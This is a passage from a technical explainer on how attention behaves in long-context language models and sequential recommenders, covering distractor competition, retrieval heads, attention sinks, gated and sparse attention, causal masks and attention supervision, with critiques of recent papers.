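7. Test the model on items that the site showed at random. KuaiRand includes some videos of this kind. If a past item predicts clicks in the ordinary logs but not on randomly shown items, the earlier recommender probably created the pattern, and the model may lose accuracy when the site changes what it shows.

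## Judging attention in long contexts

One stray click can change what a recommender suggests when it reads a few dozen purchases. Language models now read inputs of up to a million tokens, most of which may be irrelevant to the question. Attention is divided among all the passages, so the relevant one can receive a tiny share even when the model works well.

### How competition grows

Suppose one relevant token scores $m$ points above each of $N$ equal distractors. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the distractors' scores to zero. The relevant token's weight is then

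$$a = \frac{e^m}{e^m + N}$$

For $m = 5$, the weight is about 0.60 with 100 distractors, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. To keep the weight at one half, $m$ must equal $\ln N$, which is 4.6 for 100 distractors and 9.2 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of distractors raises the required $m$ by 2.3.

The relevant token's weight of 0.015 is 148 times that of any single distractor, even though it looks negligible on a heat map. The distractors' value vectors may also cancel. If all the value vectors have length 1 and the distractors' point in random directions, the weighted sum of the 10,000 distractors has a length of about 0.01, compared with 0.015 for the relevant token. A small weight in a long input is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to use a relevant input.

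### How models do on long-context tests

Two findings from 2023 suggested that models have a basic weakness with long inputs. Shi and colleagues showed that adding a single irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem could lead models to the wrong answer. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models used evidence at the start or end of a long input better than evidence in the middle. Small models still have trouble with the position of evidence. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model 20 passages per question. The model answered 52.5% of 40 questions correctly when the right passage came first, and 32.5% to 40% when that passage came later.

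The best current models do far better. In MRCR, a demanding test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must return the reply to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Outsiders cannot inspect these models' attention weights, so the evidence about attention comes from smaller open models.

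### Hard distractors

Distractors usually differ in how much attention they draw away from the right document. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, call a passage a hard distractor if it is on the topic of the question but does not contain the answer. In their illustration, the right document scores 9, hard distractors score 8 and easy ones score 1. With 100 easy distractors, the right document gets 0.97 of the attention. Replacing ten of them with hard ones cuts this to 0.21, and replacing the other 90 has a smaller effect, lowering it to 0.03. The paper's headline figure, a 76% drop in attention, matches this calculation, so it is illustrative rather than measured.

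The measurements support the general pattern. Gao and colleagues filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with one correct passage and a varying mixture of hard and easy distractors. The hard ones came from a search of Wikipedia, and a language model removed any that contained the answer. The easy ones repeated a sentence about green grass and blue sky. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm.

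They also measured scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that attend most to the right passage. On average, the passage led the easy distractors by 7 to 10 points and the hard ones by only 2 to 3. The average gap between the two kinds was 5.83 points, so one hard token takes as much attention as $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ easy ones. For a right passage of $G$ tokens among $D$ distractor tokens, of which a share $p$ are hard, the attention on the passage is roughly

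$$a(p) = \frac{G}{G + D\left[(1-p)e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,e^{-\Delta_h}\right]}$$

where $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ are its leads over easy and hard tokens. With 125 tokens in the passage, 128,000 distractor tokens and leads of 8.3 and 2.5, the attention falls from 0.80 with no hard distractors to 0.10 with 10% and 0.01 with 100%. Gao and colleagues' own formula treats the whole passage as one token, which would put its attention at only 0.03 before any hard distractor appears.

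Their filtering experiment fits the formula less well. One run started with 80% hard distractors and removed only those, while another started with 20% and removed only random Wikipedia passages. As the context shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both, even though hard text fell from about 102,000 tokens to 21,000 in the first run and stayed at 26,000 in the second. If hard distractors were the main competitors for attention, removing random passages should hardly help. Either length itself lowers accuracy at this scale, or random passages compete much more strongly than the repeated sentence for which the researchers reported the margins. Filtering out hard distractors gave a clear extra benefit only when almost none remained.

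A search system can make the competition worse, because it selects passages that resemble the question. This may explain a result in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), where GPT-4.1 answered better from a randomly sampled haystack than from retrieved passages within the same token budget, even when the retrieved passages included the evidence. GPT-5 did about equally well with both.

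### Length, rivals and contradictions

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated length from content more cleanly. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. Liu surrounded the statement with equal lengths of either neutral text or statements of the same form, and tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

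Neutral text had almost no effect on the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which stayed at 96% or higher up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. At 32,000 tokens, the typical probability of the right code was less than a hundredth of its value without filler.

Most of this loss came from statements that gave the river a different code, with nothing in the text to indicate which code was right. With one such rival statement, even an ideal reader would have to split its probability between two codes and would lose $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, about half of the 1.37 nats that Qwen lost. At 32,000 tokens, with about 50 rivals on average, an even split would account for 3.9 of the 4.76 nats that Qwen lost.

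The same problem affects an experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues. They hid a sentence containing a secret numeric code among 50 other sentences, then replaced some of the others with copies of it that differed only in the number. The table compares each result, based on 15 trials, with the result expected from guessing evenly among the codes.

| Rival codes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
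|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Even guessing | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Guessing produces nearly the same curve, including the steep early drop that Ghaffari and colleagues attribute to interference from confusable text. Their comparison of 300-record contexts is more informative, because every question in it has one right answer. When all the records used the same template but described different characters, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 100% to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's from 100% to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and more than a third of the calls to Claude had failed. Competition between similar records is real, but much milder than the experiments with contradictory codes suggest.

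#### Whether attention predicts the loss

Liu also recorded how much attention the evidence received in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

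Much of this predictive power comes from the contradictions. Rival codes divide attention and make the answer ambiguous, so attention and accuracy would fall together even if neither affected the other. In contexts without a rival, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Liu did not intervene on attention and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal. Gao and colleagues did intervene, by sharpening the softmax so that high scores counted for more, and accuracy fell. But the model had not trained with sharper attention, so the drop is weak evidence about the attention it normally uses.

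### Effective distractors

Ghaffari and colleagues derive a bound for distractors with random scores. They assume that the scores of $N$ distractors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the evidence never scores above $\gamma$. If the evidence gets less than a share $\rho$ of the attention, the model is right with a probability of at most $a_0$, the rate it could reach without the evidence. A single distractor is enough to push the evidence down to $\rho$ if it scores at least $b = \gamma + \tau\ln(1/\rho - 1)$, where $\tau$ is the softmax temperature, normally 1. One distractor stays below $b$ with probability $q = \Phi(b/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and all $N$ do so with probability $q^N$. Accuracy is therefore at most

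$$q^N + \left(1 - q^N\right)a_0$$

For any fixed $\gamma$, the bound falls to $a_0$ as $N$ grows. Avoiding this requires a score that grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, the approximate size of the largest of $N$ normal values.

This growth looks slower than the $\ln N$ of the simple formula because the bound counts only the strongest distractor. For $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 distractors, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is 4.3. But the distractors together add about 16,500 to the denominator, so evidence with a score of 4.3 would get only 0.4% of the attention. It would need a score of 9.7 to get half, so the bound is only a minimum and meeting it is far from enough.

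$N$ should count only effective distractors, the tokens that score close to the evidence. A filter can reduce this number, but it may also discard the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this trade-off on GPT-4.1 with 100 questions that each required two passages. With the full context, accuracy was 66% at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000 and 57% at 512,000. At the longest length, they also used a keyword search to keep only 16 passages. For the questions where both required passages survived, accuracy was 71%, compared with 59.5% from the full context. But the search lost a required passage for 21% of the questions, so overall accuracy rose by only two points.

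### Retrieval heads

A few attention heads retrieve most of the evidence in a long context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text and asking the model to repeat it. A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same token the model is producing. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and classified heads above 0.1 as retrieval heads, which made up only 3% to 6% of heads.

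Disabling the 50 highest-scoring retrieval heads reduced performance on the needle test to below 50% in every model. Disabling 50 random heads did much less harm. With only some of the retrieval heads disabled, a model might answer that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, where the sandwich should be eaten. Answers from memory hardly changed, but step-by-step reasoning got worse because it requires looking back at the question.

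These results show that the model needs the heads for copying, not just that the heads attend to the right place. Random heads are a weak control because they may come from less important layers. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) therefore compared disabling retrieval heads with disabling an equal number of other heads from the same layers, and disabling the retrieval heads still did more harm. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that the heads also matter at lengths other than those used to find them. Disabling heads identified at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy to 9.1% for text and zero for images at lengths of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens.

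The copying score can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning when the model paraphrases the passage or reasons from it, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. An analyst who studies diagnoses or purchases should select heads by their attention to known evidence and test them on separate examples.

### Why averaging over heads hides the evidence

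Suppose a model has 1,000 heads. Ten retrieval heads each give the evidence 0.8 of their attention, and the other 990 each give it 0.001. The evidence's average weight is then about 0.009. A distractor that gets 0.01 from every head has a higher average, even though the ten heads that matter select the evidence almost perfectly.

*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) found this pattern in three language models. To answer each question, the models had to follow one record to another. They answered 81% to 95% of the questions correctly, but no method that combined attention across heads kept both records for more than a tenth of those questions. One well-chosen head kept both for 39% to 71% of them. When the models could see only the records chosen by that head, they answered 72% to 87% of those questions correctly, compared with 21% to 67% when the combined methods chose the records.

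Some heads may even give less attention to the evidence than to other text. *Jevidence* (2026) describes a method that locates evidence by learning a weight for each head, and 43% to 47% of the total weight was negative. This is a good reason not to average all heads equally, but it doesn't prove that the negatively weighted heads give the evidence less attention, because a negative weight can also subtract background attention that several heads share.

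### How irrelevant text weakens an answer

Irrelevant text can lower a model's score for the correct answer even when it doesn't suggest a different one. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1 points, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3.

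They traced the effect through the model in stages. Early feed-forward layers add associated information to both "Germany" and "Computers", and the information about Germany is still present when the irrelevant sentence is added. Some heads then copy words from that sentence to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Heads that pick out a suitable answer attend little to the sentence, but this doesn't remove what other heads have already copied.

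To find the heads responsible, Kukreja and colleagues multiplied each head's attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the right answer. They call the highest-scoring ones intrusion heads. By attending to "Computers", these heads promote words about computers but hardly affect "Berlin" directly. "Berlin" loses support mainly because the heads contribute less from the question. This loss was much smaller when the researchers used neutral filler for comparison, so part of it comes from having any text before the question.

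Blocking the heads' attention to the added text removes that text's contribution to their outputs, and the softmax redistributes the freed attention over the remaining positions. If 0.4 of a head's attention was on the added text, the contributions from the other positions grow by a factor of $1/(1-0.4) \approx 1.67$.

On four reasoning and question-answering tasks, blocking about ten heads per model (roughly 1% of the total) recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 31%, because the larger set included heads that also attend to useful evidence. The ten heads were identified with a simple test of factual recall, and blocking them also helped on the other tasks, which is strong evidence that they contribute to the accuracy loss. The score used to identify them requires both high attention to irrelevant text and a loss of support for the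 answer, so high attention alone would not have been enough.

### Telling three failures apart

When a model gives a wrong answer although the evidence is in its input, there are three main possibilities. It may not have attended to the evidence, it may have attended to the evidence without using it, or it may have attended to a distractor and used that. Suppose a patient's record gives a drug dose of 5 mg and a later entry changes it to 3 mg. Asked for the current dose, the model answers incorrectly. An analyst can narrow down the cause in four steps:

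1. Give the model only the later entry and the question. If it still fails, the long record is not the problem.
2. Measure the retrieval heads' attention to the later entry, and compare it with records of similar length that the model handles correctly.
3. Change the 3 mg to 4 mg and check whether the probabilities of the possible answers move.
4. Change the old 5 mg to 7 mg and check whether the answer follows.

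| Failure | Attention to the evidence | Effect of changing the evidence | Effect of changing the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not attended to | Low | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evidence attended to but not used | Normal | Little or none | Little or none |
| Distractor attended to and used | Low or normal | Often small | The answer follows the distractor |

The failures can overlap, because a distractor may determine the answer by drawing attention away from the evidence. To check whether low attention caused the error, the analyst can raise the evidence's score in the retrieval heads and see whether the answer recovers. If it doesn't, the result means little unless attention shifted to the evidence. Dangal and Shakya checked for this shift in their experiments.

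Changing a value is safer than hiding the surrounding text. When Liu hid neutral filler from attention but kept every token's position number, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points. The same filler did no harm when visible. Training had probably never included such large gaps between positions.

Wu and colleagues observed two of these failures. When models invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, a typical attention sink. In other errors, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

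Some evidence also suggests that models can attend to relevant input without using it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. Their deeper layers attended more to the relevant region than to the rest, even when the answer was wrong. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) trained simple classifiers on models' internal vectors. The classifiers could almost perfectly locate the right entry in a long list when the model failed to report it. But a classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so neither result shows at which point the evidence was lost.

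Some studies cannot separate failures of attention from other failures. In *MemTrace* (2026), three long-context models failed to use the evidence for 80% to 83% of 279 questions, although a simple search program could find it. The evidence was therefore easy to find, but the models may not have attended to it. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) sorts an AI agent's errors by whether the agent missed a memory, was distracted by one, or attended to one that was wrong. It bases these categories on attention patterns, which cannot by themselves show that a distracting memory changed the agent's decision.

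In other tasks, attention does not predict the error. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) examined models that forget sounds from earlier in a conversation. The models' attention was no more spread out in failed trials than in successful ones, and after 16 turns most layers attended more to the relevant turn than to filler turns. Comparing attention by layer could still miss a change in a few heads.

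Allchin's experiments show most clearly why the test needs interventions. Each context held 16 short records, including two outdated values for the key in question, and the latest value was correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Cases where an outdated record got more attention than the current one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 43% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 45% |

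Attention in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma favoured outdated records about equally often, but Qwen nearly always answered correctly and Gemma was wrong almost half the time. In all four models, hiding the current record changed every correct answer, while hiding a random record changed at most 5% of them. Gemma's accuracy rose to at least 98% when Allchin left it only two records, chosen by a small network trained to find the current one. The outdated records had therefore caused Gemma's errors, while Qwen had attended to them without using them in its answers.

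## Changing the model or its training

Gemma's errors in Allchin's experiment nearly disappeared when a small network selected the records for it. Other remedies change the attention calculation, the training or the data so that the model itself selects better. Most studies of these remedies measure only accuracy, which any of them can raise without making the attention weights more faithful. A model with faithful weights can still rely on spurious cues.

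### Attention wasted on uninformative positions

A sink gives a head somewhere to put attention it has no use for. A gate gives the head another way to contribute nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, computed each head's weighted average as usual, then multiplied it by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output}_i = \sigma(x_i W_g)\odot\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

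Here $x_i$ is the vector at the current position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which positions it attends to.

In a language model with 15 billion parameters, adding a gate reduced the first token's share of the attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 6.03 to 5.76. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The gate slowed the model by less than 2%.

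Removing the sink probably explains little of the gain in accuracy, because other kinds of gate improved perplexity while leaving much of the sink in place.

| Type of gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| After the weighted average, different for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| After the weighted average, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
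| After the weighted average, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The shared gate achieved 85% of the improvement in perplexity but kept almost two thirds of the sink. The gate made little difference on long inputs within the training length. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a long-context test, and the ordinary model scored 79.5. When Qiu and colleagues extended the models to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary model 31.7.

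They did not test faithfulness, and a gate can make a heat map more misleading. If a head gives a pneumonia diagnosis a weight of 0.6 while its gate is at 0.05, the map shows a strong focus on the diagnosis, but the effective weight is only 0.03. In an ungated model, an inactive head usually shows up as an attention sink. Analysts of gated models should therefore measure contributions after the gate.

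#### Tasks that require a sink

A model with ordinary softmax attention cannot do some tasks without a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves this for a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else.

Suppose the trigger is a discharge code, and the record so far contains two blood results with values of 4 and 6. Any softmax average of the two lies between 4 and 6, so before the code appears, the head can output zero only by giving nearly all its attention to a position whose value is zero. The blood results can't have values of zero themselves, because the head's output depends on them once the code appears. Positive and negative results might average to zero in one record, but not in every record.

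In a one-layer model, the attention on the first token must approach 1 at every non-trigger position as the error approaches zero. In a deeper model, at least one layer must have such a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a solution without a sink, using ReLU attention, which can give every position a weight of zero. The need for a sink therefore comes from forcing the weights to add up to 1, not from the task alone.

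Removing the sink from a trained model is risky for the same reason. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an earlier finding that language models broke down when the first few tokens dropped out of their memory, and recovered when four of those tokens stayed.

#### Million-token models

The question in Rizwan and colleagues' title is still open. They trained four models of about a million parameters each and tested them on at most 768 tokens. They plan to test Kimi K3, a language model that combines gated attention with linear attention, on a million tokens, but have not yet done so.

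A linear attention layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each position with all earlier ones. Kimi K3 uses such layers for 69 of its 93 layers. Rizwan and colleagues estimate that this reduces the memory needed for a million tokens from about 2.5 tebibytes to 24 gibibytes. But linear attention layers produce no attention weights over positions, so an attention heat map of this model could cover only the other 24 layers.

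In the small models, adding a gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%. This result is inconclusive because the share in the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three random seeds. The gate had also barely learned to close, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model. The versions with linear layers never learned the retrieval task, probably because Rizwan and colleagues had left out part of Kimi K3's design.

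They also conclude that removing sinks and reading the whole input evenly are separate problems, because the gated model had a smaller sink but depended more on where the answer was. Their figures conflict on how much the answer's position mattered. In one breakdown, the gated model's recall rose from about 22% for answers near the start to 50% for answers near the end. In another, it was 35.7% for answers in the first quarter of the input and 35.9% for those in the last.

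Changing the training objective had the clearest effect. The ungated model gave the first token 31.6% of its attention when trained to predict every token, but only 4.9% when trained to predict just the final answer. Recall was about a third in both cases. A medical model that predicts one outcome per patient may therefore have weaker sinks than one that predicts every next event. However, recall was close to the 25% expected from guessing among the values in the input, so larger models may behave differently.

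### Attention spread too thin

In a long history, many small weights on irrelevant events can add up to most of the attention. One remedy replaces softmax with a function that can return exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$a_j = \max(0,\; s_j - \tau)$$

Sparsemax sets the threshold $\tau$ so that the weights add up to 1. Entmax is a family of functions that includes softmax, sparsemax and functions intermediate between the two.

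Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, instead adjust the weights after the softmax. Their Elastic-Softmax computes

$$a_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \text{softmax}(s_{ij}) + \frac{\tau}{i}\right)$$

where $i$ is the number of visible positions, and each head learns its own $\tau$, starting from −1. At that starting value, only positions with more than an equal share of the attention keep any weight. If all the scores are equal, every weight is zero, so the head doesn't need a sink.

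Another remedy keeps softmax but multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input. To keep the same weight, a relevant event must outscore the distractors by a margin that grows with the logarithm of their number, so the natural factor is proportional to $\ln n$ for $n$ events. The table uses $\ln n/\ln 100$, which leaves scores unchanged at 100 events. The second column shows each method's results for the pneumonia diagnosis, blood count, vaccination and eye test, which scored 2, 1, 0 and 0. The last two columns give the weight of a relevant event that scores 5 points above every distractor.

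| Method | Weights on the four events | Relevant event, 100 distractors | Relevant event, 10,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Softmax with length scaling | 0.35, 0.26, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Entmax (halfway to sparsemax) | 0.83, 0.17, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsemax | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Elastic-Softmax, starting value | 0.36, 0, 0, 0 | 0.59 | 0.015 |

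Elastic-Softmax removes the distractors but does not strengthen the relevant event, while the other sparse methods do both.

A hard selection can discard evidence the model needs. Sparsemax and Elastic-Softmax both drop the blood count here. If a high count makes pneumonia more dangerous, this head can no longer combine the two, though another head might. Sparsemax also makes such a mistake hard to correct in training. A small change in a discarded event's score doesn't affect the output, so the gradient for that score is zero. Length scaling never discards an event, but it magnifies wrong rankings. A distractor that scores one point above the evidence gets 2.7 times the evidence's weight, and doubling the scores raises this to 7.4 times.

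Fu and colleagues combined Elastic-Softmax with a change to the position encoding, and up to 60% of the attention weights became zero. In a model with 340 million parameters, average accuracy on eight commonsense tests rose from 47.3% to 48.0%. It is unclear whether the sparse weights helped, because a version labelled "- Elastic" scored 48.4%. If the minus sign means they removed Elastic-Softmax, accuracy was higher without it.

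Their metrics cover accuracy, sparsity and sinks, but not faithfulness. A weight of exactly zero is still more informative than a small one, because it means that position contributed nothing directly to the head's output. But information from that position may have reached the head through another position, if an earlier layer copied it there.

### Attention to the wrong events

#### Rules written by experts

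If experts know that one type of event cannot affect another, they can prevent the model from attending to the first when it predicts the second. Yang, Mei and Eisner (2022), in *Transformer Embeddings of Irregularly Spaced Events and Their Participants*, give the example of Eve, who emails Adam, and Frank, who emails Eve. Frank doesn't see Eve's emails to Adam, so the model may use only Frank's past emails to predict his next one, but it may use both Eve's and Frank's to predict Eve's next one. Each permitted link has its own attention head, so the model can use different information from each type of event.

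The model also adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that a head can give little attention to every event. If four events all score −3, their weights add up to 0.17 instead of 1.

Yang and colleagues tested rules on logs of robot football matches. One rule was that only the player with the ball can kick or pass. The rules substantially improved predictions of the next event, but a recurrent model with the same rules did about as well as the attention model. On a log of television viewing, the recurrent model with rules made fewer errors in predicting the next programme. The gains therefore came more from the rules than from attention.

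The rules may help more by limiting which events can come next than by limiting what the model attends to. The football data have 528 types of event, but only about 20 are possible at any moment. Ruling out the others raises the chance of a correct random guess from 0.2% to 5%. Testing a version that restricts only the possible next events, and lets the model attend to any past event, would separate the two effects.

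The experts' rules are causal assumptions, which the model does not test. If Eve starts copying Frank on her emails to Adam, the rule hides a real influence. A rule also blocks only direct attention. If a prediction may attend to a prescription, and the prescription may attend to a diagnosis, the diagnosis can still affect the prediction. This is correct when the diagnosis is an indirect cause, but a forbidden spurious cue can affect the prediction in the same way. Developers should change the forbidden cue in test records and check that the predictions stay the same.

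#### Learned masks

Nobody can write such rules for a shop with thousands of products. *Denoising Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the model learn what to ignore. In its example, a father buys a phone, headphones and a laptop for his son, and a bag and trousers for his daughter. The model should ignore the bag and trousers when it predicts the laptop. The paper's method, Rec-Denoiser, multiplies the attention weights by a mask of zeros and ones, and a penalty during training encourages zeros.

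Adding Rec-Denoiser to SASRec raised the hit rate by 8% and NDCG by 12% on average across five datasets. Both scores come from ranking the right item against only 100 random ones. When Chen and colleagues replaced up to a quarter of the training items with random products, Rec-Denoiser kept more of its accuracy than entmax did. Its main training method runs the model twice per step to estimate the gradient of its mask.

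These results do not show that the masks find irrelevant purchases. Rec-Denoiser also includes a penalty that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input, which may account for some of the gain. More fundamentally, the mask in the published formulas depends on the positions of two items and not on what the items are, so it may mostly have learned how far back to look. If it learned to block attention from the fifth item to the second, it would do so for every customer, including one whose second purchase was the phone.

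Xu, Zhu and Ng (2025), in *Multi-Item-Query Attention for Stable Sequential Recommendation*, address the reliance on the latest item by computing queries from several recent items instead of one. Using ten items raised SASRec's top-ten hit rate from 15.7% to 17.9% on MovieLens-1M, where histories are long, but the rate fell from 2.7% to 0.2% on Amazon beauty products, where histories are short. The change leaves the residual connection in place, and Kozaki and colleagues found that this connection carries most of the last item's influence.

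#### Learned causal graphs

In *CausalRec*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to select events by cause. In their example, people who buy a phone case often buy a cable too, but only because they have just bought a phone. CausalRec estimates a graph from the covariances between the vectors in the model's last layer (how they vary together). If the graph links two items, CausalRec multiplies their attention score by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. It leaves other scores unchanged.

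The table gives NDCG@10 for this version and for one that blocks attention between unlinked items.

| Dataset | SASRec | CausalRec | CausalRec with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 59.2 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| Foursquare (restaurant visits) | 20.8 | 39.9 | 30.4 |
| LastFM (music) | 13.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| KGRec-music | 75.4 | 79.7 | 71.8 |

Blocking did worse than strengthening on all four datasets, and on KGRec-music it did worse than plain SASRec. This is direct evidence that a hard selection can discard useful items. CausalRec added only about 0.35 seconds per pass through the training data.

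The gain in accuracy is large, but the causal claim depends on several assumptions. Hou and colleagues use a theorem that identifies the causal graph if all effects are linear, the graph has no loops, and each variable has independent noise of equal variance. Equal noise variance makes it possible to infer the direction of an effect. Suppose $x$ causes $y$, $x$ has a variance of 1, and $y = 0.5x$ plus noise that also has a variance of 1. The variance of $y$ is then 1.25, so the variable with the smaller variance is the cause. If the noise in $y$ has a variance of only 0.5, the variance of $y$ is 0.75, and choosing the variable with the smaller variance would wrongly identify $y$ as the cause.

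Hou and colleagues argue that layer normalisation makes the noise variances equal, but it rescales each vector inside the model, which has no bearing on how unpredictable people's purchases are. The value vectors that stand in for the noise also aren't independent, and the same is true in Rohekar and colleagues' method.

The published method for ruling out loops has a more serious flaw. It requires

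$$\text{trace}\left(e^{W\odot W}\right) = n$$

for $n$ items, and takes $W$ to be the covariance matrix. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it gives a link from phone to case the same strength as a link from case to phone, and cannot show which caused which. It also has variances on its diagonal, which count as loops. For two items with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the left side is about 5.6 instead of 2. The condition holds only if every entry is zero, so in practice the penalty can only shrink the covariances.

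The assumption of independent noise also rules out hidden common causes, such as a phone bought in another shop. The evidence that the graph is causal is four examples in which it linked films from the same series. A causal reading is plausible, but similarity between the films would produce the same links. Hou and colleagues could test the graph on synthetic purchases with known causes, and compare its effect on accuracy with that of a random graph with the same number of links.

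### Telling the model where to look

Sometimes people can mark the relevant part of each training example. Attention supervision then adds a penalty when the model's heat map falls elsewhere. In *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the examples are images and the marks are outlines of the object to recognise. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

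where $\alpha$ is the average heat inside the outline, $\beta$ is the average heat outside it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The heat comes from Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, and not from attention weights.

Hundal and colleagues trained six kinds of model on breast ultrasounds, pets and flowers. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with supervision from rougher marks, which a pretrained model called CLIP produced automatically. The study is unusual in measuring three outcomes separately:

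- **Alignment.** The overlap between the heat map and the outline, as a share of their combined area, was 34% to 81% with CAMAL and 2% to 13% with the CLIP marks.
- **Faithfulness.** When the researchers removed the hottest pixels first, the models' confidence fell faster with CAMAL. The area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller than with the CLIP marks.
- **Accuracy.** CAMAL had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but beat the CLIP marks in only half of them.

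The two kinds of supervision produced similar accuracy, but the models' heat maps highlighted very different regions, so accuracy alone would not have shown which models focused on the object.

The faithfulness result has a possible weakness, because removing the object will probably lower the confidence of any model that recognises pets or flowers. Applying CAMAL's maps to a model trained without them would show whether the supervision changed what the model uses or only improved the map. The removal test also does not show that the models ignore the background. Putting the same object on a different background would test that directly. Most of the extra work is in making the marks, since the method needs only one extra gradient calculation per batch of images.

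Sequence models need new tests because the causes of a patient's pneumonia can't be outlined the way a cat in an image can. Doctors can highlight the events they find convincing, and training that penalizes attention for differing from those highlights will make the heat maps more plausible. The model may still use other events through the residual connection or through heads that the penalty doesn't cover. Developers should therefore test the supervised model by replacing the highlighted events and then the suspected spurious cues, and compare the changes in its predictions with those of an unsupervised model.

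### Changing the data

If the problem comes from patterns in the training data, changing the attention calculation may not help. A common remedy is to train on equal numbers from each group, but this is often not enough. In the cancer study by Lübberstedt and colleagues, a model trained on 500 patients with each cancer could still use the difference between the cancers in how common metastatic disease was. To remove that shortcut, the outcome must be equally common in both groups.

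Weighting the training examples can achieve this for any recorded cue. Each patient with outcome $y$ and cue $c$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

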